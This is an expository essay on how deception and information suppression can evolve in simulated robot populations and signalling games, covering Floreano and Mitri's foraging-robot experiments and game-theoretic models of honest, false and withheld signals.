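# Whether Deception and Information Concealment Can Emerge from Selection in Simple Multi-Agent Populations

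## How selection works in artificial populations, and what counts as concealment

Artificial evolution produces behaviour without anyone writing it by hand. A program generates a population of agents at random, measures how well each one does at some task, copies the best with small errors, and repeats the process with the copies. The agents may be simulated robots, small programs competing for processor time, or abstract players in a game. Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines might be easier to evolve than to design (Floreano and Keller, 2010, *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*). The first experiments in evolving autonomous robots followed in the early 1990s.

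Biologists have since used the technique to study questions that are hard to test in living species, such as how communication begins and why it is sometimes dishonest. In several experiments, the agents came to withhold useful information from each other or send signals that misled others, although nobody had programmed them to do either.

### One generation, with numbers

In a simple example, ten agents forage in an arena with one patch of food. Each agent has a lamp and two genes, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine its behavior. The food gene sets how well the agent finds the patch and stays on it. The lamp gene is the probability that the agent lights its lamp while on the patch. In the first generation, all twenty gene values are random.

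An agent's score, or fitness, is the number of seconds it spends on the food in a 100-second trial. The food patch is too small for all the agents. If they already tend to drive towards lit lamps, an agent that flashes its lamp on the food draws a crowd and gets pushed off. If good foraging adds up to 80 seconds and crowding removes up to 20, the score is 80 × food gene − 20 × lamp gene.

| Agent | Food gene | Lamp gene | Seconds on food |
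|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 68 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 62 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 56 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 44 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.3 | 42 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.9 | 22 |
| G | 0.4 | 0.5 | 22 |
| H | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10 |
| I | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 |
| J | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |

The experimenter keeps the top 20%, A and B, as parents. Agent C forages as well as A and better than B, but it loses 16 seconds to its lamp and so isn't selected. A and B produce ten offspring. Through recombination, an offspring can take its food gene from one parent and its lamp gene from the other, and one that combines A's 0.9 with B's 0.1 will score 70, more than either parent. Mutation occasionally changes a gene at random, so another offspring may have a lamp gene of 0.6, score about 60, and probably leave no offspring. Mutation aside, the average lamp gene has dropped from 0.50 to about 0.15 in one generation.

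The experimenter never scored the lamps. The score is seconds on the food, and the penalty for flashing came entirely from the other agents' crowding. Nor did any agent give up flashing: C flashed as readily at the end of its trial as at the start, and then it left no copies. (The example cheats in one respect. It holds the penalty fixed, whereas in a real run the attraction to light is heritable too, so the cost of flashing rises and falls with the number of agents that follow the light.)

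*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) describes simulated robots controlled by a small neural network with 11 inputs and three outputs. Eight inputs measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view, two detected food or poison under the robot, and one was a constant. The outputs drove the left track, the right track and a blue lamp. Each of the 33 connections had a weight, and the lamp came on whenever the weighted sum of the 11 inputs was above zero. So there was no gene specifically for lighting the lamp at food. A robot that went dark when it reached food might have a strongly negative weight between its food sensor and its lamp.

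The population had 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten. After ten one-minute trials, the program ranked all 1,000, kept the top 200 and paired them at random. It recombined each pair's genomes with probability 0.2 and flipped each of a genome's 264 bits with probability 0.01, or between two and three flips per offspring on average. Mitri ran 20 independent replicates of 500 generations, each starting from new random genomes.

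Ranking is only one way to pick parents. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* also lists roulette-wheel selection, which needs a number for each agent's fitness, and tournaments, which need only a comparison between candidates. "Selection" here means only that a better score gives an agent better odds of reproducing, which is true of all three methods.

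### Cues and signals

A sender is an agent whose behaviour carries information, and a receiver is an agent that responds to it. When a blackbird gives its alarm call and nearby birds dive for cover, the blackbird is the sender and its neighbours are the receivers.

Plenty of informative behaviour has no such purpose. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, give the example of a small rodent whose rustling on the forest floor at night lets an owl find it. The rodent gains nothing from this. The rustling is a cue, because it informs others but selection did not shape it to do so. The blackbird's call is a signal, because selection shaped it through its effect on receivers. For a behaviour to count as a signal, Mitri also requires that the receivers' response evolved.

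A cue differs from a signal in the history of the behaviour, which a single observation will not reveal. A lamp flash in the first generation of an experiment is at most a cue, because the behaviour was set at random. The same flash 200 generations later may be a signal. Artificial populations are useful for studying this change because the experimenter can watch a cue become a signal.

Cues also help explain how signals originate, which is an old puzzle. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes the problem for robots: a signal and a suitable response have to evolve together, yet either one alone may be useless or harmful, in which case selection can discard it before the other appears. If some behaviour is already informative by accident, receivers can evolve a response to it first. Mitri illustrates this with an injured bird, whose floundering is a cue to predators that it will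 be easy to catch. Once predators reliably go for floundering birds, a healthy parent can flounder to draw them away from its chicks, which turns the cue into a misleading signal.

Selection can also make a cue less informative. Concealment, or information suppression, is an evolved or learned reduction in the information that others can get from an agent's behaviour. The rodent cannot cross the forest floor in silence, as Mitri and colleagues point out, but it can change its gait or avoid the noisiest ground. Behaviour that reveals little is not necessarily concealment, so a claim that a population conceals information needs a baseline for how much the behaviour would have revealed if selection had not acted on it.

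### Silence, noise and false signals

National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* lists stealth, camouflage, jamming and lies as ways to keep information from others. For an agent with a lamp, the options are to keep it off, flash it at random, or flash it in the wrong place, and each affects the receiver differently.

Suppose a receiver must choose between two patches, only one of which has food. Without help, it picks correctly half the time. That stays true if the sender never flashes, or if it flashes equally often at both patches, though in the second case the receiver may waste some effort following the light. But if the sender flashes at the empty patch nine times in ten, a receiver that follows the light finds food only one time in ten, which is much worse than guessing.

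But a receiver that *avoids* the light finds food nine times in ten. A consistently false signal carries the same amount of information as a consistently true one, and it misleads only while receivers keep responding in the old way. Something has to sustain that response, such as a supply of honest signals that receivers would do worse by ignoring. Receivers can't adapt to a silent or noisy sender in the same way, because its behaviour contains nothing to reinterpret.

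Silence conceals a location only if agents are also silent elsewhere. If every agent keeps its lamp lit everywhere except on the food, a dark agent reveals where the food is.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, called the light emitted by one evolved robot population deceptive. Two years later, Mitri's thesis examined the same kind of population in more detail and concluded that the robots were suppressing information, not deceiving. The thesis defines a deceptive signal as one that leaves receivers worse off than no signal would, and a merely unreliable signal as one that leaves them worse off than an unselected cue would. A behaviour can easily meet one definition and not the other, so the meaning of any claim about deception depends on which comparison it uses.

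### Functional and intentional deception

In everyday speech, a liar means to be believed, but biologists also need a word for cases where that intention is doubtful or absurd. The cognitive scientist Greg Bryant gives the usual solution in Discover's *Are Humans the Only Animals That Lie?*, where he says that an animal can functionally deceive others without being aware of it or intending it. The opossum that plays dead is the familiar example. Functional deception is signalling that misleads receivers and persists because misleading them benefits the sender, whatever the sender represents or intends. The great tits that Mitri mentions also fit this definition. They give false alarm calls at a crowded food source, the other birds flee, and the caller eats.

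Intentional deception is an attempt to make another believe something false, so it requires some representation of what the other believes. Good cases are hard to establish. Scientific American's *Deception in the Animal Kingdom* retells the primatologist Frans de Waal's story of Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo that limped only in certain company. Yeroen may have wanted the onlooker to think he was lame, or he may only have learned that limping in front of that animal went well for him, which requires no theory about anyone's beliefs. The same article says that drongos, African birds that steal food after raising false alarms, intend to deceive, but then calls this a hypothesis, which seems the right level of confidence.

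Most evolved agents seem too simple to represent another agent's beliefs. When a robot's controller consists of 33 connection weights running straight from sensors to motors and lamp, it is difficult to see where such a representation could be. When researchers report deception in such a population, they can only sensibly mean functional deception.

### What the designers fix and what they leave open

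"Without explicit design" has a narrow meaning here, because the designers still set many of the conditions for selection. In the experiments of Floreano and colleagues, they gave robots a point for every 50 milliseconds on the food and deducted one for every 50 milliseconds on the poison. They equipped each robot with a camera, floor sensors and a ring that could glow blue. They made food and poison look identical from a distance, so that information about location would be useful, and made the food source small enough that only eight of the ten robots in a group could feed at once. They also fixed the breeding rules, including the level of selection (whether individuals or whole groups compete to reproduce) and the relatedness of group members, which runs from 0 for random groups to 1 for clones.

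Random genomes initially determined when a robot lit up and whether it drove towards blue light, drove away from it, or ignored it. Selection then shaped both behaviours, which the designers had not specified. A claim that deception or concealment "emerged" is only about these two behaviours.

Before evolution began, the designers had built an incentive to hide into the 2007 scenario, but not the hiding itself. One could object that this leaves little to emerge. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* remarks that the scenario did not especially encourage communication, which is a fair description of the scoring, since no robot earned a point for lighting up. But the food source had room for only eight of the ten robots, so attracting others put a robot at a disadvantage when unrelated robots competed individually. One can test how much the hiding depends on this incentive by changing the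 fixed conditions and seeing whether the behaviour changes too, as the robot experiments did with relatedness and the level of selection.

Such gaps between score and behaviour also appear in more ordinary tasks. Floreano and Keller describe round two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive through a maze, with six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. In every replicate, the best robots came to drive with the six-sensor side in front, because those that went the other way hit more corners. They also settled at about half their top speed, because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots ran into walls. The score specified neither the direction of travel nor this speed, though an engineer could have predicted both results.

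Some experimenters specify less in advance. The simulated world in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* has no explicit fitness function. Two robots reproduce when they come close to each other, and a random robot dies with each birth. The designers still chose this reproduction rule and supplied the communication channel.

### Selection is not learning

Each agent in the invented population above kept the same two genes throughout its trial, so all the change happened between generations. The same is true of the robots that Floreano and Keller review, whose connection weights could not change during a lifetime. Mitri's robots did have a brief memory. After a robot left the food or the poison, the input that had registered it faded by 5% every 50 milliseconds, falling to half in about 0.7 seconds. This affected what the robot did next, but not how it would respond to the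 same inputs a minute later.

Learning changes the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, the form that matters most here, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its own weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A learning agent may flash often early on and hardly at all later. From outside, the end result can look identical to that of an evolving population, which loses its conspicuous flashers because they leave fewer offspring.

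Researchers often combine evolution with learning. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* describes simulated robots that learned by reinforcement how to forage, wait for a partner and mate, while evolution adjusted the five weights that determined which of these a robot did at a given moment. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* uses a single measure, skill at driving to a series of target points, as both the fitness for breeding and the reward for learning. "Lamarckian" means that offspring inherit what their parents learned, and populations with this kind of inheritance finished about 25% fitter than those that inherited only unlearned traits.

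The experimenters in that study measured each newborn robot before and after it learned. A separation like this is needed to tell whether a behaviour evolved or was learned. In a population that only evolves, the ancestry and scores of the genomes are enough to trace how flashing near food became rare. For an agent that also learns, its reward history is needed too.

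## When mathematical models predict honest, false or withheld signals

In 1978, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that deception should be more common among animals than their colleagues had assumed. As Mitri summarises the argument, a mutant that gains by deceiving its honest neighbours will leave more offspring than they do, and those offspring will also deceive, so deceivers should take over an honest population.

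But selection also acts on receivers. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues point out in *Honest signalling made simple* that a receiver should heed a signal only if it benefits from doing so on average. If most signals are false, receivers that ignore them do better, and then senders gain nothing by signalling. This reasoning predicts that animals will eventually stop signalling and responding to signals, yet birds still do both. Most proposed explanations for why signals remain informative come from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others do.

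### Two patches and a lamp

Take again the receiver that must choose between two patches, each equally likely to be the one with food. The sender knows where the food is and can light a lamp at either patch for free. The receiver sees only the lamp. The sender may benefit from company at the food, perhaps because two animals spot predators sooner than one, or it may suffer because there isn't enough to eat. (The numbers here, like those in the other worked examples below, are only illustrations.)

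| Receiver goes to | Receiver's score | Sender's score if company helps | Sender's score if food is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| The empty patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the sender benefits from company, the sender and receiver both do best when the lamp marks the food. A sender that lit the empty patch would lose 0.4 points, and a receiver that ignored the lamp would lose 0.5 points on average. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the arrangement is an equilibrium.

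If food is scarce, no informative signal lasts. While receivers follow the lamp, senders that light the empty patch do better. Once those senders are common, receivers that avoid the lamp do better. Senders that light the food then do better again, and the cycle repeats. At the only equilibrium, the lamp carries no information and receivers find the food half the time.

That uninformative equilibrium also exists when senders benefit from company, so a common interest makes honest signals possible but doesn't guarantee them. If senders light their lamps at random, receivers have no reason to look at them, and if no receiver looks, no sender has a reason to light the right patch. Dean (2017) calls this "babbling" in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* and says that theory can never rule it out without further assumptions.

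The interests of real senders and receivers often overlap only partly. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in 1982. Suppose the food lies somewhere along a ten-metre wall, with every point equally likely. The receiver wants to stop exactly at the food, but the sender wants it to stop one metre further on. Exact reports can't last, because a sender that added a metre to each report would get receivers to stop where it wanted until they started subtracting the extra metre.

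A vague report can remain stable, though. Suppose the sender has two messages, "near" for food in the first three metres and "far" for food in the other seven. The receiver does best to go to the middle of the reported stretch, at 1.5 or 6.5 metres. A sender with food at exactly three metres wants the receiver at four, which is 2.5 metres from either stopping point, so it has no preference between the messages. If the food is closer, it prefers "near", and if the food is further away, it prefers "far". The sender therefore has no reason to send a false message.

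The boundary depends on how much the sender's and receiver's preferences differ. If the sender wants the receiver to overshoot by *g* metres, the boundary falls at 5 − 2*g*. At an overshoot of 2.5 metres, the "near" stretch vanishes and talk carries no information. At very small overshoots, the sender can use many more than two messages. The tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication* describes the same pattern, in which messages become fewer and coarser as preferences diverge, until they carry almost no information.

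### Signalling to relatives

In the scarce-food game, the sender loses whenever the receiver finds the food, but selection can still favor helping the receiver if the two are relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene can spread by causing its carrier to help others that carry copies of it. His rule is that selection favors helping when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the receiver's gain and *c* is the sender's loss.

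A receiver that guesses scores 0.5 on average, and one that follows a truthful lamp scores 1, so *b* is 0.5. The sender's average score falls from −0.2 to −0.4, so *c* is 0.2. Selection therefore favours signalling the food when *r* is above 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. In a species like ours, a sender should inform a full sibling (*r* = 0.5) but not a half-sibling (*r* = 0.25) or a stranger.

Below the threshold, the sender does best if the receiver goes to the *empty* patch, so the rule predicts false signals and not just a lack of help. A false signal benefits the sender as long as receivers believe it, but once they stop, it is no better than sending no signal.

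The level of selection also matters. A truthful lamp gives the pair a combined 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points, and a false one gives them none. If reproduction depends only on the group's total, selection favors honesty even between unrelated individuals. Mitri's robots fit both predictions, evolving reliable signals when group members were close relatives or when whole groups competed.

### Costs, and who has to pay them

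For decades, biologists usually explained why unrelated animals believe each other's signals with the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. A long tail makes it harder for a peacock to escape predators, and the danger is greatest for a weak peacock, so a long tail is evidence of strength. As Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) recounts, Alan Grafen proved in 1990 that such a system can be stable, because a weak male would gain no advantage by growing a long tail.

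John Maynard Smith reduced the idea to a game between a parent and a chick, which he named after Sir Philip Sidney. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) lays out its payoffs. Only the chick knows whether it is hungry or full. Suppose that going without food reduces a hungry chick's fitness by 0.8 and a full chick's by 0.4, that feeding the chick reduces the parent's fitness by 0.3, and that their relatedness, *r*, is 0.5. The parent counts half of the chick's gain as its own, so it gains 0.4 by feeding a hungry chick and 0.2 by feeding a full one. Because only the first gain exceeds the 0.3 the parent loses, it should feed only hungry chicks.

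The chick, however, counts only half of the parent's loss. A meal is worth 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 to a hungry chick and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to a full one, so full chicks also have a reason to beg. If begging reduces a chick's payoff by 0.3, for example, it benefits hungry chicks but not full ones. Any reduction between 0.25 and 0.65 keeps begging honest.

Begging is only a small handicap in most bird species that biologists have tested, according to Quanta Magazine, which counts against the theory. The magazine also describes a 1997 analysis by Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues, which found that the handicap needed to keep a signal honest can be so severe that both parties would be better off if the signal had never evolved. It is hard to see how a population would get into that position.

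Later work showed why honest senders need not lose anything by signalling. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed equilibria in which senders signal honestly at no loss, even though sender and receiver have conflicting interests. The loss that a sender would suffer by lying deters it from doing so. In the example above, begging could be honest even if hungry chicks lost nothing by it, provided that a full chick would lose more than 0.25 by begging.

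Signalling in paper wasps seems to work this way. Chisausky and colleagues describe a species in which broken black spots on the face advertise fighting ability. The spots probably take very few resources to produce, but a weak wasp with a strong wasp's face suffers more attacks from other wasps than an honest wasp does.

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* gives a general method for calculating the costs of signals at an honest equilibrium. An honest signal can have any cost there, even a negative one, meaning it benefits the sender whatever the receiver does. Honesty depends on a trade-off in which a stronger signal would get the sender a better response, but the sender would lose more in other ways than that response is worth.

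Biologists still disagree about how much of Zahavi's idea to keep in light of this. Chisausky and colleagues accept what they call the handicap hypothesis, that costly signals can be honest because of their cost, but reject the handicap *principle*, that all honest signalling under conflict is honest for this reason. Some critics reject both. The two sides don't really dispute the mathematics of lying, and fieldwork has to establish which mechanism is common in nature.

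Lying can also lead to later losses, because a receiver that ignores a known liar deprives it of whatever its future signals would have earned. *Honesty through repeated interactions* (Rich and Zollman, 2015) shows that repeated encounters can sustain honesty in the Sidney game even when receivers can't detect deception directly. This mechanism requires individuals that meet again and receivers whose behaviour depends on past encounters, which many simple artificial agents can't remember.

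### Lies that pay while they are rare

Communication can persist even when liars lose too little to keep every signal honest. Suppose a bird loses 1 unit of food by fleeing from an alarm call, and the equivalent of 20 by staying put when the hawk is real. Fleeing is the better choice as long as more than one call in twenty is true. False calls can therefore become very common before birds that ignore alarms do better than birds that flee. Past that point, a false call gains the caller less and less. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy does worse as it becomes more common.

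The same reasoning applies to begging. In a variant of the previous chick-and-parent example, a chick loses only 0.1 by begging, and a quarter of chicks are hungry. Complete honesty is impossible, because a meal is worth 0.25 to a full chick, more than it loses by begging. But if every chick begged, parents would do better to feed none of them, and begging would then be wasted effort.

The population can settle in between. If parents feed 40% of beggars, a full chick expects to gain 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 by begging, which equals the cost, so it does equally well whether it begs or not. If all the hungry chicks and a third of the full ones beg, half of the beggars are signalling falsely, but a beggar is still twice as likely to be hungry as a chick picked at random. Feeding a beggar then brings the parent an average gain of 0.3, which equals the parent's cost. Neither parents nor chicks can do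 better by changing their behaviour.

Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed in 2013 that it exists in several signalling games and that simulated populations can reach it. Kane and Zollman then drew 1,000 random sets of payoffs for which full honesty was stable and ran each game from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of these games, very few populations ended up honest.

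Kane and Zollman also let chicks choose between a signal that reduced their fitness a lot, which could support full honesty, and one that reduced it only a little, which could support only partial honesty. In the vast majority of 1,000 random games, more starting populations reached the partly honest equilibrium than the fully honest one. The result is limited because the simulations had no mutation or chance events and compared full honesty with only one alternative. Begging that barely reduced fitness was also unlikely to lead to partial honesty. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect evolution to produce full honesty just because full honesty would be stable.

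Hybrid equilibria are hard to find in nature because they can look like honest signalling with some noise. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then feed it. The parents might be responding unpredictably, as the theory requires, or waiting for the food to digest. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2025) adds chance events to the model and suggests that the resulting dynamics could help biologists detect hybrid equilibria in the wild.

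Having more than one receiver also helps deception survive. Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006), in *Why Animals Lie*, modelled signallers that deceive fairly often without receivers losing all belief in them. According to the New York Times (2006), the model has two receivers, where earlier ones had one. The sender may do best by being honest with one receiver, while the other eavesdrops and uses the information for itself. A sender that can't address them separately has to choose one signal for both, and in the model honesty and deception coexist stably.

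### When silence gives the sender away

So far, senders have been free to say anything. When a sender can hide what it has but can't fake it, withholding can be surprisingly difficult.

Suppose senders have a quality of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, in equal numbers. Each wants receivers to rate it as highly as possible, and can either display its true quality or hide it. At first, receivers rate any sender that hides at the average, 50, so the 75s and 100s gain by displaying. The senders still hiding now average 25, so receivers lower their rating to 25, and the 50s gain by displaying. That leaves the 0s and 25s, with an average of 12.5, so the 25s display too. In the end only the 0s hide, and receivers can infer that any sender that hides has a quality of 0.

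Economists call this process unravelling. Selection can produce the same result without any reasoning by receivers, by favouring those that treat silence as bad news. But if receivers keep rating silent senders at 50, only the top two groups ever display.

The process can also stop if displaying reduces a sender's payoff. If the reduction is 15, senders of quality 25 would end up with 10 by displaying and 12.5 by hiding, so they stay hidden along with the 0s. The same happens if half of all senders are unable to display, whatever their quality. Receivers then rate silent senders at about 39, because many of them could not display, and the 25s are rated higher if they stay silent.

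Unravelling also requires that all senders benefit from pushing the receiver's estimate in the same direction and that receivers know what a sender could have shown. Foraging robots at a scarce food source don't fit these conditions well. A robot on the food benefits from being mistaken for one that has found nothing, and a robot that has found nothing gains little by proving it. No robot has a reason to disclose first, so silence can stay uninformative. A lit lamp also proves nothing, because a robot can light it anywhere.

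### Deceivers among cooperators

Deception can also be a way to get help without returning it. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models a large population whose members meet repeatedly in pairs. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they hide it, which lowers their payoff by *d*.

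Cooperators fail to act against an open defector in a proportion *s* of encounters, and deceivers also fool them with probability *q*. A cooperator therefore helps a deceiver with probability *q* + *s* − *qs*. A rare deceiver can invade a population of cooperators if its payoff, *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d*, is greater than the *b* − *c* that cooperators get from each other.

McNally and Jackson used *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. Suppose hiding lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.15. If deception works 80% of the time, a deceiver earns 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.15 = 1.11 while cooperators earn 1, so deceivers spread. If it works only half the time, deceivers earn 0.75 and disappear.

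The deceivers' success doesn't last, however. Once they have driven out the cooperators, hiding still lowers their fitness but no longer benefits them, so open defectors replace them. *Information-theoretic models of deception* describes a similar effect in simulations, where even a very small, short-lived group of deceivers can tip a population towards exploitation. An observer who arrived afterwards would find no deceivers and might not realise there had been any.

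For deceivers to persist, deception has to work less well as it spreads. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators might learn to spot it, and they set *q* to 1 minus the proportion of deceivers. With the payoffs above, their equations give a stable mixture of about 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers. Everyone earns about 0.47, less than half what they would earn in a purely cooperative population. However, McNally and Jackson assume that cooperators get better at detecting deception as it spreads, and this skill does not evolve within the model.

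The model predicts more deception in species that cooperate in more ways. McNally and Jackson tested this in 24 primate species, scoring each from 0 to 3 according to whether its members form coalitions, share food and help raise others' young. Species with higher scores had more reports of deception, even after adjusting for the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain and for how much each species had been studied (*p* = 0.005 for the full data). McNally and Jackson call the result initial support, which seems fair because almost all the reports were anecdotes. They also expect deliberate deception to be very rare in non-human species.

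*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) models groups instead of pairs. In its game, five players drawn from a population of 100 can each contribute 1 unit to a common pool. The pool triples and everyone who takes part gets an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. Players may also sit out for a small fixed payoff. Strategies spread when players imitate others with higher payoffs, not through reproduction, and every simulation began with a population of open defectors.

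Punishers fine open defectors. Peer-punishers do this one offender at a time after the game, while pool-punishers pay in advance for a common punishment fund. Deceivers pay nothing into the pool but pass as contributors, so punishers leave them alone. Only interrogators can catch them. Sarkadi and colleagues ran each version of the game 1,000 times for 100,000 rounds. These were the average final shares when players always copied the better strategy, with the remainder sitting out:

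| Policing available | Deceivers possible? | Contributing strategies | Free-riding strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | No | 99% | 0% |
| Peer-punishers and pool-punishers | Yes | 20% | 62% |
| Pool-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 19% | 59% |
| Peer-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| Pool-punishers that also interrogate | Yes | 13% | 60% |
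| Peer-punishers that also interrogate | Yes | 77% | 16% |

The formulas suggest why deceivers do so much damage. Deceiving takes more effort as the share of open defectors rises, because Sarkadi and colleagues assume that visible cheating makes everyone more suspicious. A population of peer-punishers has almost no visible cheating, so the first deceiver keeps its 1 unit and needs almost no effort to hide. As deceivers replace punishers, open defection also becomes safer. That would explain why open defectors ended up slightly more common than deceivers (32% versus 29%).

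The one successful remedy, peer-punishers that also interrogated, worked only under some conditions. When imitation was somewhat weaker, contributors fell from 77% to 28%, and free-riders outnumbered them. The remedy also failed when deceivers were skilled enough. Sarkadi and colleagues gave deceivers a communicative skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that deception became the stable strategy as skill approached 1. This follows almost directly from their formulas, which multiply both the effort of deceiving and the expected penalty by 1 minus the deceiver's skill, so a perfectly skilled deceiver lies without effort and is never caught.

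## Robots evolved under four selection regimes

Theory predicts that animals should share information about food with relatives and withhold it from unrelated rivals. Breeding experiments could test this, but highly social species have long generations and are hard to breed in a laboratory. In a 2007 experiment, Floreano and colleagues used robots instead. They varied the relatedness of group members and the level of selection, then observed how the robots used their lamps.

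### The arena

At the start of a trial, ten robots stand at random positions in a square arena three metres wide. A food source is near one corner and a poison source is near the opposite one. Both glow red, and a robot can see the glow from anywhere in the arena. The food sits on a grey paper disc 25 cm in radius, and the poison sits on a black one of the same size. A robot can distinguish the discs only with the sensors on its underside, so it has to drive onto the paper to find out which source it has reached.

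A robot loses no points for lighting its blue lamp, because its score depends only on the time it spends on the grey and black papers. A one-minute trial has 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds, and each step on either paper adds or removes one point.

Blue light emitted at the food could save other robots a detour to the poison, but it could also draw a crowd to a source with room for only eight of the ten robots. Emitting light doesn't itself reduce a robot's fitness, but the crowding it causes at the food can. The light has no built-in link to food, and could equally come to mark the poison or no particular place.

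### Thirty weights

In the 2007 paper's version of the controller, ten inputs connect directly to the two tracks and the lamp. Eight of the inputs are camera readings, four red and four blue, and the other two come from the floor sensors. The robot's genome lists the 30 weights, each a number between −1 and 1 stored in eight bits.

At every step, the controller maps the weighted sum for each output into the range from −1 to 1. For each track, the sign of the result sets the direction and the size sets the speed. The lamp is on whenever its result is above zero.

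The food input is 1 on the grey paper and is multiplied by 0.95 at every step after the robot leaves. As an invented example, suppose the lamp has a weight of 0.5 for each of the four red inputs, −0.8 for the food input and zero for everything else, and that the red readings always add up to 0.3. Away from the food, the lamp's total is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the robot glows. On the food, the total is 0.15 − 0.8 = −0.65, so it goes dark. After leaving, it stays dark for 33 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, until the food input has faded enough. If both weights change sign, the robot glows only on the food and for 1.7 seconds afterwards. A robot that advertises food and one that hides it can therefore have the same wiring and differ only in the signs of their weights.

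(The 33 weights in Mitri's thesis include three for an extra input fixed at −1. The thesis also has a recombination probability of 0.2, where the 2007 paper has 0.05. The counts of replicates and the correlations are identical in the two accounts, so they evidently describe the same runs, and one set of details is probably a slip.)

### Four ways to breed

Each population had 1,000 robots in 100 colonies. Under individual selection, the 200 best robots became parents, regardless of colony. Under colony selection, all 200 members of the 20 best colonies became parents, including any poor foragers.

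Floreano and colleagues then formed new colonies of either clones or unrelated robots. For clones (*r* = 1), they bred 100 new genomes and copied each one ten times. For unrelated robots (*r* = 0), they bred 1,000 new genomes and assigned them to colonies at random. Combining the two kinds of colony with the two kinds of selection gave four regimes. Each regime had 20 replicates of 500 generations, plus 20 control populations that evolved with their blue lights disabled.

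All ten robots in a colony have the same genes, but their scores differ because they start in different places and have different luck. Under individual selection, a genome's share of the next generation depends on how many of its ten copies finish in the top 200, and a robot that helps its colony-mates raises that number. Under Hamilton's rule, too, selection favors helping a clone whenever the receiver gains more than the sender loses.

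Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that most earlier work on evolving teams used genetically identical agents and selected whole teams. For example, Marocco and Nolfi (2006), in *Origins of Communication in Evolving Robots*, evolved teams of four identical simulated robots that had to divide equally between two target areas. A team lost points for every extra robot in an area. In the most successful replicate, a robot alone in an area came to emit a signal that attracted others, and two robots together emitted a different signal that made a third less likely to enter. Crowding was a problem there too, but every robot shared its team's score, so no robot could gain by misleading another, and deception between teammates could arise only by accident.

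Evolution ran in a simulator that models the physics of the real robots, because with a single set of ten real robots, one generation of 100 colonies would take nearly 17 hours and all 160 populations would take about 150 years. At the end, Floreano and colleagues loaded evolved genomes into real robots, and they say these behaved as the simulated ones had. Their evidence is a film rather than a comparison of scores. The film shows that the behaviour works with real wheels and cameras, but doesn't establish that real populations would have evolved it equally often.

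### What robots achieved in the dark

Robots with disabled lights got no information from each other's lights, but in all four regimes they still evolved to find the food quickly and stay near it. More than half found it within the first 30 seconds.

Clones under colony selection scored highest, and unrelated robots under colony selection scored lowest. The two regimes with individual selection fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other. Floreano and colleagues attribute these results to differences in how efficiently the regimes select.

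A colony of clones gives one genome 100 trials, ten for each of its ten copies, so the colony's average score is a good measure of that genome. In a colony of unrelated robots, the average combines the scores of good and bad genomes, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. As a rough calculation, if scores follow a bell curve and depend only on a robot's own genes, the best fifth of individuals average 1.4 standard deviations above the population mean, while the robots in the best fifth of random ten-robot colonies average only 0.44 above it.

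A regime's final score is weak evidence by itself of whether its robots communicated well. It is more useful to compare them with control colonies from the same regime. No single regime is best for every task, either. When Waibel and colleagues tried the same four regimes on simulated robots that carried tokens to a wall, the best regime depended on how much cooperation the task required.

### Signals for food and signals for poison

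Floreano and colleagues calculated two numbers to describe what the robots did with their lamps. The first is the proportion of their time on the food that robots were lit, minus the same proportion for the poison. Robots that were lit for 90% of their time on the food and 20% of their time on the poison would score 0.7. The second measures attraction to blue light. The researchers placed a robot 50 cm from a stationary lit robot and checked half a second later whether it had moved closer or further away. Both numbers range from −1 to 1.

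The signalling score leaves out everything that happens on the open floor, which is most of the arena. The attraction test counts only the direction of movement, so a robot that moves slowly towards the light counts as much as one that moves quickly.

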